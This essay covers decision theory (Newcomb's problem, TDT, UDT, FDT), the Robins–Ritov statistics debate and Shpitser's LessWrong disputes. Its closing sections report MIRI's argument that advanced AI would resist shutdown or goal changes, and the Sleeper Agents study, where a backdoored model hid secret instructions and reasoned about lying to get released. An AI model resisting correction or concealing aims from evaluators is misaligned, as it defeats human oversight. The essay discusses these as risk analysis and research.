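The account has difficulty with people who first hear of the game while standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that they were committed to one box all along and discover this by deliberating, much as most people have a settled view about polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of the account, and it is, because if the answer was already fixed when the prediction was made, it is hard to see how deliberating in front of the boxes could count as choosing it. The argument works better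 as advice to people who can still shape their own dispositions. It is barely controversial for them, since, as Yudkowsky points out, even an ordinary follower of CDT would bind themselves to take one box if they could do so before the prediction.

### Which problems are Newcomb-like

Shpitser called a problem Newcomb-like if the agent's decision algorithm influences the world through something other than the decision. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the algorithm also influences the prediction. The smoking lesion problem does not, because the lesion affects the choice but the algorithm does not affect the lesion.

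This definition came out of Shpitser's exchange with a LessWrong poster who had written about CDT and conditional probability. The poster had claimed that p(s | a) and p(s | do(a)) are equal in problems that aren't Newcomb-like. Shpitser replied that this was trivially false and gave the smoking lesion as a counterexample. But the poster called a problem Newcomb-like whenever EDT and CDT disagree about the best act or, more naturally, about the probabilities. The smoking lesion is Newcomb-like under that definition, and if the test is disagreement about probabilities, the original claim is true by definition. The poster had been thinking of acts that have no causes in the graph, or whose causes the agent already knows. Shpitser agreed that the two probabilities are equal when the act has only outgoing arrows. The poster concluded that they disagreed only about terminology.

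Shpitser's definition is more useful because it separates problems that call for different treatment. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction by asking when a follower of CDT would want to bind themselves in advance. In his version of the lesion problem, a gene causes both gum-chewing and throat abscesses, although chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Resolving early to take one box would fill the box, but resolving early to avoid gum would not remove the gene. An agent who intervenes on the procedure therefore takes one box and chews gum, the answers many people find intuitive. Naive EDT recommends taking one box but avoiding gum, while ordinary CDT recommends chewing gum but taking both boxes.

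Under this definition, whether a problem is Newcomb-like depends on what counts as part of the algorithm. Spohn's case of a desire that causes cancer is Newcomb-like if the desire is part of the algorithm, but not if it is an input.

The post's author also pointed out that if agents identify themselves with the procedure, and nothing else in the graph causes it, then observing the procedure and intervening on it give the same probabilities. This weakens Shpitser's criticism of EDT, because an evidentialist who is allowed to use Shpitser's graph will reach Shpitser's answer.

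### TDT and the output of a computation

*Decision theory*, a LessWrong post from 2009, had already compared three places to intervene in Newcomb's problem. An agent that intervenes on its act takes both boxes. An agent that intervenes on its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions, takes only one, because the predictor examined that circuitry. Shpitser's and Spohn's graphs are of this second type. An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) intervenes on the output of the computation it is carrying out.

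Yudkowsky motivates this with two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose you have inspected every physical detail of both but haven't done the sum, and a reliable source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each a 50% probability. In an ordinary causal graph, the two displays are independent once you know the starting state of both machines, so the graph implies a 25% chance that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second. But both machines will show the same number, so nobody would bet on that outcome.

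Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer to the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents our uncertainty about a logical fact, and Yudkowsky denies that using it requires believing that abstract objects push physical ones around. TDT likewise treats the agent's decision as the unknown answer to a calculation. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent cuts this answer off from its causes and lets everything downstream of it change. The agent's act and the predictor's earlier act are both downstream, so the agent takes one box.

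TDT and Shpitser's graph agree about Newcomb's problem but can differ about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose you play against a distant copy of yourself that has never examined you. Changing your circuitry would not change the copy's, so an agent that intervenes on its own circuitry defects. A TDT agent cooperates, because you and the copy run the same computation.

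This extra reach requires the agent to suppose that a computation has a different output, which is impossible because the output of a fully specified computation is a mathematical fact. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz raised this objection to functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function gave a different answer. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including any claim about what the opaque box contains, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave no rule for calculating probabilities under such a supposition. Schwarz asked why the agent should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which could have been true or false. That is close to intervening on the procedure in Shpitser's graph, and it doesn't require supposing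 a mathematical falsehood.

Schwarz also defended taking both boxes. If the opaque box is empty, someone who takes only that box gets nothing, whatever decision theory they follow. An engineer might do well to build an agent that takes one box, but Schwarz denied that this makes taking one box rational for an agent already facing the boxes. I know of no neutral premise that settles this, and Schwarz conceded the same about the related case of blackmail.

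### UDT and counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. It judges policies by the beliefs it had before it observed anything, which affects its choice in problems such as counterfactual mugging.

A trustworthy predictor, usually named Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

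Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $450, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so UDT pays. But an agent that takes into account that the coin landed tails finds that paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Moving the intervention from the act to the procedure does not change this, because a procedure that pays benefits the agent only if the coin landed heads, and the agent knows it did not. Shpitser's remedy for Newcomb's problem therefore makes an agent pay only if the agent also ignores the result of the toss.

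The right choice is much less clear here than in Newcomb's problem. One LessWrong commenter regarded paying as a plain loss of $100. Another thought the case for paying depended entirely on the stipulation that Omega is honest, since in real life such a request would look like a scam. A reputation for paying could be worth having, but that reward would come in the future, so ordinary CDT can take it into account.

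### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put these theories into one formal framework. They give each variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. With U for utility and o for what the agent has observed, three of the theories maximise these quantities:

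EDT: E[U | D = d, o]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), o]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

FDT uses a "logical" graph, in which changing the agent's rule also changes the rule of anyone running the same code, while CDT uses an ordinary physical graph. The theories differ in what kind of dependence counts and in whether the agent updates on its observations, which gives six combinations that MacDermott and colleagues compare on three problems. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you can see whether the million is there, and the predictor has put it there if it predicted that you would take only one box on seeing the money.

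| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both | cooperate |
| EDT without updating | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT without updating | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version, an agent could resolve to take one box only if the million is missing, which would falsify any prediction of its actual act. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the decision rule, in particular on what the agent would do on seeing the million. The rule exists before both the prediction and the choice, so the earlier prediction can depend on the later choice without backward causation. Some LessWrong commenters instead drew an arrow from the choice to the prediction and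 accepted backward causation. That gives the right sum of money but changes the problem, which as usually stated rules out backward causation.

Newcomb's problem alone does not show which row Shpitser's proposal belongs in. Intervening on a physical procedure matches CDT without updating, while MacDermott and colleagues liken Spohn's theory to FDT with updating. Both approaches lead to taking one box, and their results differ only in the other two columns.

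The framework also helps answer whether Shpitser's proposal is still CDT. One participant in the LessWrong debate held that CDT is only the formula that weights outcomes by p(y | do(a)), so finding the right graph is a separate task. Another called Spohn's theory an extension. MacDermott and colleagues describe two experiments. In the first, an experimenter assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee, and people assigned both boxes end up $1,000 richer on average than people assigned one. In the second, the experimenter assigns decision rules at random before the prediction, and people assigned the rule of taking one box end up $979,000 richer. Both figures are causal effects derived from the same graph. Shpitser's claim that CDT only needs the right graph therefore understates the revision, because his proposal keeps CDT's method of calculating effects but changes what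 the agent is taken to be choosing.

In *IDT again*, Schwarz reached a related result from the opposite side. Schwarz found that standard causal models make it hard to justify taking both boxes, because the agent should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever they decide, so the decision can't be treated as a disturbance from outside the graph. Schwarz took this as a reason to doubt that causal models suit decision theory.

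Someone also has to supply the graph, as in the medical problems. A commenter on *Decision theory* imagined a predictor that only checks people's foreheads for a red dot, which always accompanies a mental disorder that makes them take one box. Everyone else has a blue dot and takes both. This predictor's record could be as good as that of one that reads decision procedures, so the record of past games can't distinguish the two. But with the dot-based predictor, a person with a blue dot gains nothing by taking one box.

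The experiment with randomly assigned rules would settle the matter for physical graphs, but FDT has no such test. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent would discover what depends logically on its decision rule. They suggest that EDT without updating is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only correlations between rules and outcomes and seems to differ from FDT only on disputed cases such as the smoking lesion. Shpitser, however, counted those cases against EDT.

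## Disputes over Bayesianism, research standards and AI risk

Every decision theory in these debates takes probabilities as an input. On LessWrong, the usual account of where they should come from is Bayesianism. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the data, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D).

Bayesians use the posterior P(H | D), the probability of a hypothesis H given the data D. Frequentists instead judge a method by how well it would perform over many repeated samples, whatever the truth is.

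In *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, Shpitser complained that LessWrong had many fans of Bayes who couldn't define it. Bayes' theorem follows from the basic rules of probability, so frequentists use it too. By Shpitser's definition, an analysis is Bayesian if it aims at a posterior distribution, and more so if the analyst doesn't care whether the estimate is consistent, that is, whether it approaches the truth as the data grow. The user cubefox replied that LessWrong users care about Bayesian epistemology, a philosophical theory of rational belief, which has little to do with Bayesian statistics. But the two are more closely related than this reply suggests, because anyone who treats Bayes as the ideal of reasoning has to explain the cases in which Bayesian estimates do badly.

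Shpitser also objected to people casually dismissing other methods. During the argument over HIV treatment, an opponent called the g-formula "an ad-hoc frequentist device". Shpitser guessed that the opponent had based this on a Google search or two, and said that such remarks made LessWrong look like a quasi-religion. The opponent admitted to having found only a few papers. Shpitser was right about the formula, which Bayesians can use as well as frequentists. In another thread, a poster accused Shpitser of the same fault, saying Shpitser didn't know how much Yudkowsky had written about Bayesianism. Someone answered that no regular on the site knew more about statistics than Shpitser, and a Bayesian biostatistician replied claiming to know more.

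### The Robins–Ritov example

Shpitser found most of the debate between Bayesians and frequentists old and boring, but recommended one exchange for its definite technical point. It concerns an example that James Robins and the statistician Ritov published in 1997. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simpler version, which Shpitser restated as a medical problem.

Doctors assign a drug by a known rule, which gives each patient a probability of treatment based on recorded characteristics. We want to know what share of patients would die if everyone got the drug. Suppose the rule treats 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, with these invented results:

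| | Patients | Treated | Deaths among the treated | Deaths divided by probability of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 500 | 400 | 240 | 300 |
| Healthy | 500 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

Half of the treated patients died, but that figure is too high because the sick were more likely to get the drug. Dividing each death by the patient's probability of treatment corrects for this. It gives 350 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 35%. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Let π(x) be the probability of treatment for a patient with characteristics x, let R be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and let Y be 1 for those who die. The estimate is then

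(1/n) Σ_i R_i Y_i / π(X_i).

It is right on average because a patient with characteristics x enters the sum with probability π(x), and the division cancels that probability.

With two kinds of patient, a Bayesian has no trouble either. The death rates are 60% and 10%, and their average is 35%. But Robins and Wasserman imagine 100,000 characteristics and only 1,000 patients. Almost every possible kind of patient is then missing from the data, which reveal next to nothing about most of the death rates, θ(x). The Horvitz–Thompson estimator doesn't need them. If every patient has at least a probability δ of treatment, then with probability at least 1 − α the estimate is within

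√( log(2/α) / (2nδ²) )

of the truth, whatever the death rates are. The guarantee can be loose. With δ at 10%, the 95% margin is 43 percentage points for 1,000 patients and about 4 points for 100,000. But it doesn't get worse as the number of characteristics grows, and Robins and Wasserman mention refined versions of the estimator that waste less information.

A Bayesian puts a prior on the function θ and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data for each possible θ:

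L(θ) ∝ Π_i θ(X_i)^(R_i Y_i) (1 − θ(X_i))^(R_i (1 − Y_i)).

The treatment rule π doesn't appear because it is known and contributes only a constant that cancels. Given the same records, the Bayesian will therefore reach the same answer whatever the rule was, unless the prior connects θ to π. Robins and Ritov proved that an estimator that ignores π can't be uniformly consistent, so no sample size guarantees that its answer will be close to the truth for every possible θ.

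Assuming that similar patients have similar death rates doesn't help much, since among 1,000 people with 100,000 characteristics hardly anyone is similar to anyone else. An assumption strong enough to make up for this would badly bias the result. The difficulty goes away if a fair coin decides every treatment, because a Bayesian analysis with a suitable prior then does as well as the frequentist method.

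The Nobel laureate in the title is the economist Christopher Sims, who suggested that a Bayesian could discard the original data and model the ratios R_i Y_i / π(X_i) instead. A prior that makes θ depend on π can also reproduce the Horvitz–Thompson answer. Robins and Wasserman called such manoeuvres "frequentist pursuit" and asked why anyone would bother. They also thought a sincere prior wouldn't connect θ and π, because once you have asked the people who set the treatment rule what they believe about the death rates, you should learn nothing more about those rates from the rule itself.

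Sims gave a better answer in the comments on their post. Sims argued that treating θ and π as independent amounts to being sure that the main complication is absent, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance. The raw 50% in the table is wrong because death rates and treatment probabilities are correlated. A doctor who suspects this has a good reason to use a prior that connects them, even with no wish to imitate frequentists.

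Finding such a prior is still hard. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, also studied several other problems and found that intuitive priors gave poor estimates where good, simple frequentist ones exist. The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) is sceptical of the wider conclusion but accepts the mathematics. It objects to the idea of a "committed" Bayesian who would never adapt the prior to the problem.

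Robins, Hernán and Wasserman repeated the argument in a simplified form in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models* (2014). A LessWrong commenter claimed to have found a mistake in it within ten minutes, objecting that Bayesian estimates do depend on the treatment rule because the rule affects who is treated. That is true but doesn't answer the argument. After observing the records, a Bayesian whose prior treats the two functions as independent learns nothing further from the rule, whereas the Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses it.

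### Bayes as an ideal

The Robins–Ritov example helped turn at least one reader away from Bayesianism. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a LessWrong post, is by someone who had remained a "hardcore" Bayesian through three years of a doctoral programme at Stanford. The writer had hoped for a single prior covering everything a person knows, from which the right model for each problem would follow. Wasserman's version of the example weakened that hope, and a simpler example ended it.

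Suppose a program correctly predicts whether cancer patients will survive in 990 of 1,000 test cases. A Bayesian who treats its accuracy as a single unknown number, with all values equally likely beforehand, gets a 99% interval from 97.8% to 99.5%. But a prior about the whole world has to cover how survival depends on every characteristic of a patient. If it lets survival vary freely between patients, an estimate of even the average survival rate stays near 50% regardless of the data. If it makes survival vary very smoothly, it implies that all patients have about the same chance of surviving. A Bayesian can change the prior to get the average right, but may have to change it again to answer a question about some complicated subgroup.

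A commenter asked why a Bayesian couldn't just model the subgroup. The author replied that someone with strong beliefs about the whole survival function would use them, and saw no principled place to stop. I think the commenter's approach is sensible as statistics, but it gives up the single prior the author had hoped for.

Nate Soares of MIRI responded at length in the discussion of *The trouble with Bayes*. He took Bayesian theory to describe how an agent would reason if it could see all the logical consequences of its beliefs at once. He compared it to the Carnot engine, which engineers study as the theoretical limit of efficiency without expecting to build one. He thought people with limited time should use whatever works, including frequentist tools.

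Soares at first doubted that the frequentist estimate in the Robins–Ritov example would converge on the truth, but it does, for the reason given above. He then argued, more convincingly, that a guarantee holding for every possible θ also protects against an adversary who hides the deaths among patients the doctors rarely treat. Someone who fears such an adversary, he said, should have a prior that connects θ to π, and will then get the right answer.

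An opponent of Soares objected that frequentists are not the only ones who demand the right answer from a reasonable amount of data, and that almost any treatment rule except a coin toss causes the problem. The opponent added that causal inference could supply an infinite family of such cases. The two ended up nearly agreeing. Soares was happy to use any prior that worked, and the opponent's only complaint was that the idea behind it had come from frequentists.

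Soares's defence preserves Bayesianism as an ideal, since a suitable prior exists. But the ideal gives an analyst little practical guidance here, because the analyst must understand why the treatment probabilities matter before choosing that prior. Another participant in the discussion had begun to lose faith in the ideal itself, because nobody had made progress on what an ultimate prior should represent or how to construct one.

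### Academic publishing and MIRI

Shpitser's complaint about careless dismissals was part of a broader view of how people should present intellectual work. Shpitser wrote that academics compete for attention, that clarity and rigour help them win it, and that nobody has time for "half-baked ramblings on a blog or forum somewhere". Readers will usually skip an argument if they have to work out what it is and whether anyone has checked it.

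Shpitser's blunter test for people who believed they knew better than the professional associations was that, if they were right, they should be making money from it. The user dxu replied, drawing on Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, that an institution can do its job badly without leaving an outsider any way to profit. Another user, localdeity, gave the example of American medical training. If the country requires doctors to have more schooling than their work needs, you can't profit from knowing this, because the law forbids you to hire people with less. Shpitser's test works for claims that someone can bet on or build a business around, but many criticisms of institutions aren't of that kind.

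MIRI drew this sort of criticism. One LessWrong critic listed Yudkowsky's decisions to skip college and not to have TDT peer reviewed as mistaken bets against academia, and said that MIRI still published very few reviewed papers per researcher. Someone who had worked on MIRI's mathematics once considered peer review "nice but not necessary", but later advised joining the academic conversation on academia's terms.

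Wei Dai, who proposed UDT and had earlier designed a form of digital money, defended the outsiders. Dai said that academics had written hundreds of papers on electronic cash before Bitcoin without coming close to its design, while the few people working outside universities quickly converged on similar ideas. In decision theory, he said, academic opinion had hindered him. He had assumed that philosophers were right about taking both boxes, so he tried to build a theory that recommended this and also recommended defecting against a copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma. The result was much more complicated than UDT. Dai added that publishing took a lot of effort, since a leading journal might reject nine submissions in ten, and that a published paper might still not attract the few readers able to build on the work.

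The other side answered that most of the ingredients of Bitcoin and UDT came from academia. They argued that outsiders sometimes make an advance that academics can't, but that the field then stalls unless the advance is brought back into academia. Dai denied that decision theory had stalled, and worried that outsiders who imitated academia might lose whatever had let them make the advance. Dai's examples show that outsiders sometimes lead, but they provide little evidence of how often, because they leave out the outsiders whose ideas failed. Those failures leave fewer records than failed academic papers do.

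MIRI also published some work in academic venues. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, collected outside reviews of MIRI's papers. One reviewer declined to credit a paper on machine-checked proofs with a certain idea because the idea had not appeared in peer-reviewed work. MIRI pointed out that it had, in a paper by Fallenstein and Soares at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein later defended functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The complaint is fair about quantity and about the early years, but MIRI's decision theory did receive some academic review.

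### The "cult" thread of October 2021

By 2021 Shpitser's comments had become more hostile. That October, LessWrong users were discussing a post about life in and around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a related organisation that ran rationality workshops. When one user wrote that MIRI and CFAR were not a cult, Shpitser quoted the remark and asked what being "a cult space monkey" felt like from the inside. He then compared the thread's participants to television viewers who take years to notice that the hero is abusive.

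In response, a moderator praised Shpitser's expertise and earlier explanations of causal inference, but noted that Shpitser's last five comments all had negative scores and warned that a ban was likely if this continued. The moderator had also looked through older comments and found them more heated and less informative than expected. A newcomer who opened with the same remark would have been banned at once, but Shpitser got more leeway for past contributions.

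Other users defended Shpitser. One said that an expert's references and explanations were worth having, and that readers could vote down the bad comments. Another thought the rudeness itself had some value, because people in a close-knit group may defer to leaders when everyone else seems to, and may treat each other's opinions as new evidence. Someone who ignores the group's etiquette, the user argued, can break that pattern. The user dxu, who had called for the moderators to consider acting, replied that one could get the same benefit without the insult, for instance by writing only that saying something doesn't make it true.

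Shpitser's question raised a reasonable point, since members of cults also deny being in one and a member's denial is therefore weak evidence. But the comment offered no evidence that MIRI or CFAR was a cult, and it was little help to people weighing first-hand accounts. When Shpitser wrote of "cult dynamics" again in another thread, the user Viliam replied that discussing a problem in public is the opposite of how cults behave.

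### Shpitser on AI risk

After mentioning the talk on Newcomb's problem, Shpitser wrote that none of this work was interesting or "relevant for AI safety", and pointed instead to research that uses causal ideas to make models fair and robust. For people who wanted to worry about the end of the world, Shpitser listed "climate change, pandemics, and the rise of fascism".

Shpitser gave no argument for this ranking. The existence of other dangers doesn't make AI safe, and Shpitser didn't address any of the reasons people had given for thinking it dangerous. The remark about Newcomb's problem is easier to support, since few systems in use face a predictor of the required kind, but Shpitser didn't explain the reasoning for that either.

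Shpitser tended to offer bets instead of arguing. When one user worried about AI in the coming years, Shpitser proposed betting that nothing bad would happen. The user FeepingCreature said it would be a hard bet to win. Shpitser took this as an admission that nothing bad was likely, but FeepingCreature had meant that it is hard to collect winnings after a catastrophe. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay now and the worrier to pay back a larger sum later if no catastrophe has happened.

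### Deep learning and causal questions

The 2018 LessWrong post *deep learning deeper flaws* summarised several critiques of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. One was Pearl's argument that such networks learn associations and can't infer the effects of actions from them. Shpitser agreed in the comments, arguing that deep learning is a form of regression, which predicts one variable from others, and that a causal question usually isn't a regression problem. He said more data or computing power wouldn't help because deep learning was the "wrong tool for the job".

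The user interstice replied that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful actions, were already playing the video game Dota 2, and that this seemed to require causal understanding. Shpitser agreed that reinforcement learning can answer causal questions, because the system can run an almost unlimited number of experiments in a toy world. But he credited this to the combination of reinforcement learning and deep learning, rather than to deep learning alone.

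This is correct for a network that only fits a fixed set of records. The two coin models had identical records but different effects, so fitting can't distinguish them. But the limit comes from the data, and a human statistician with the same records couldn't distinguish them either. An AI system can overcome this limit as people do, by experimenting or by learning from others what causes what. For example, a model trained on medical textbooks can draw on causal claims that others established. Pearl's mathematics therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what systems built from neural networks can do.

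Shpitser went further and predicted that deep learning combined with reinforcement learning would "run out of steam" well before reaching human-level AI. The prediction has fared poorly so far, as systems built this way have kept improving and now write software and prove new theorems. Shpitser was willing to bet on it, and interstice offered odds of 20 to 1 that no such human-level AI would arrive within 25 years, a good deal for anyone more than about 95% sure of that. Shpitser asked for a bet that would be settled sooner. Interstice suggested a two-legged robot that learned to run over rough ground within five years, but Shpitser said this wouldn't be surprising or count as progress towards general intelligence. They never agreed on terms.

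### The present case for concern

Shpitser's remarks don't answer the kind of argument MIRI makes in *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the risk of extinction from AI. MIRI first argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In Go, for example, programs went within about a year from never beating a professional in a match to never losing to one. MIRI also argues that a system able to complete long and difficult tasks must keep pursuing an aim despite obstacles, and that being shut down or given a different aim would be an obstacle to almost any aim. Developers can train a system's behaviour but can't check which aims the training has produced. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully.

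None of these steps uses Newcomb's problem, TDT or UDT, so someone could share Shpitser's low opinion of that work and still find the argument convincing. Its weakest part is the move from "could have the wrong aims" to "almost certainly will". MIRI relies here on an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but left them with a taste for sugar that now harms them. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce unintended aims, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 90%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom MIRI quotes in support, has suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, though in 2024 he also put the risk at more than 50%.

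MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024) as evidence from existing systems. In that study, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model hid them when evaluated and reasoned, though incompetently, about when to lie to get released. MIRI expects such deception to become a more serious problem as models improve. The experiment supports the worry that tests can miss a dangerous aim, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will produce one, because the researchers put the instructions there.
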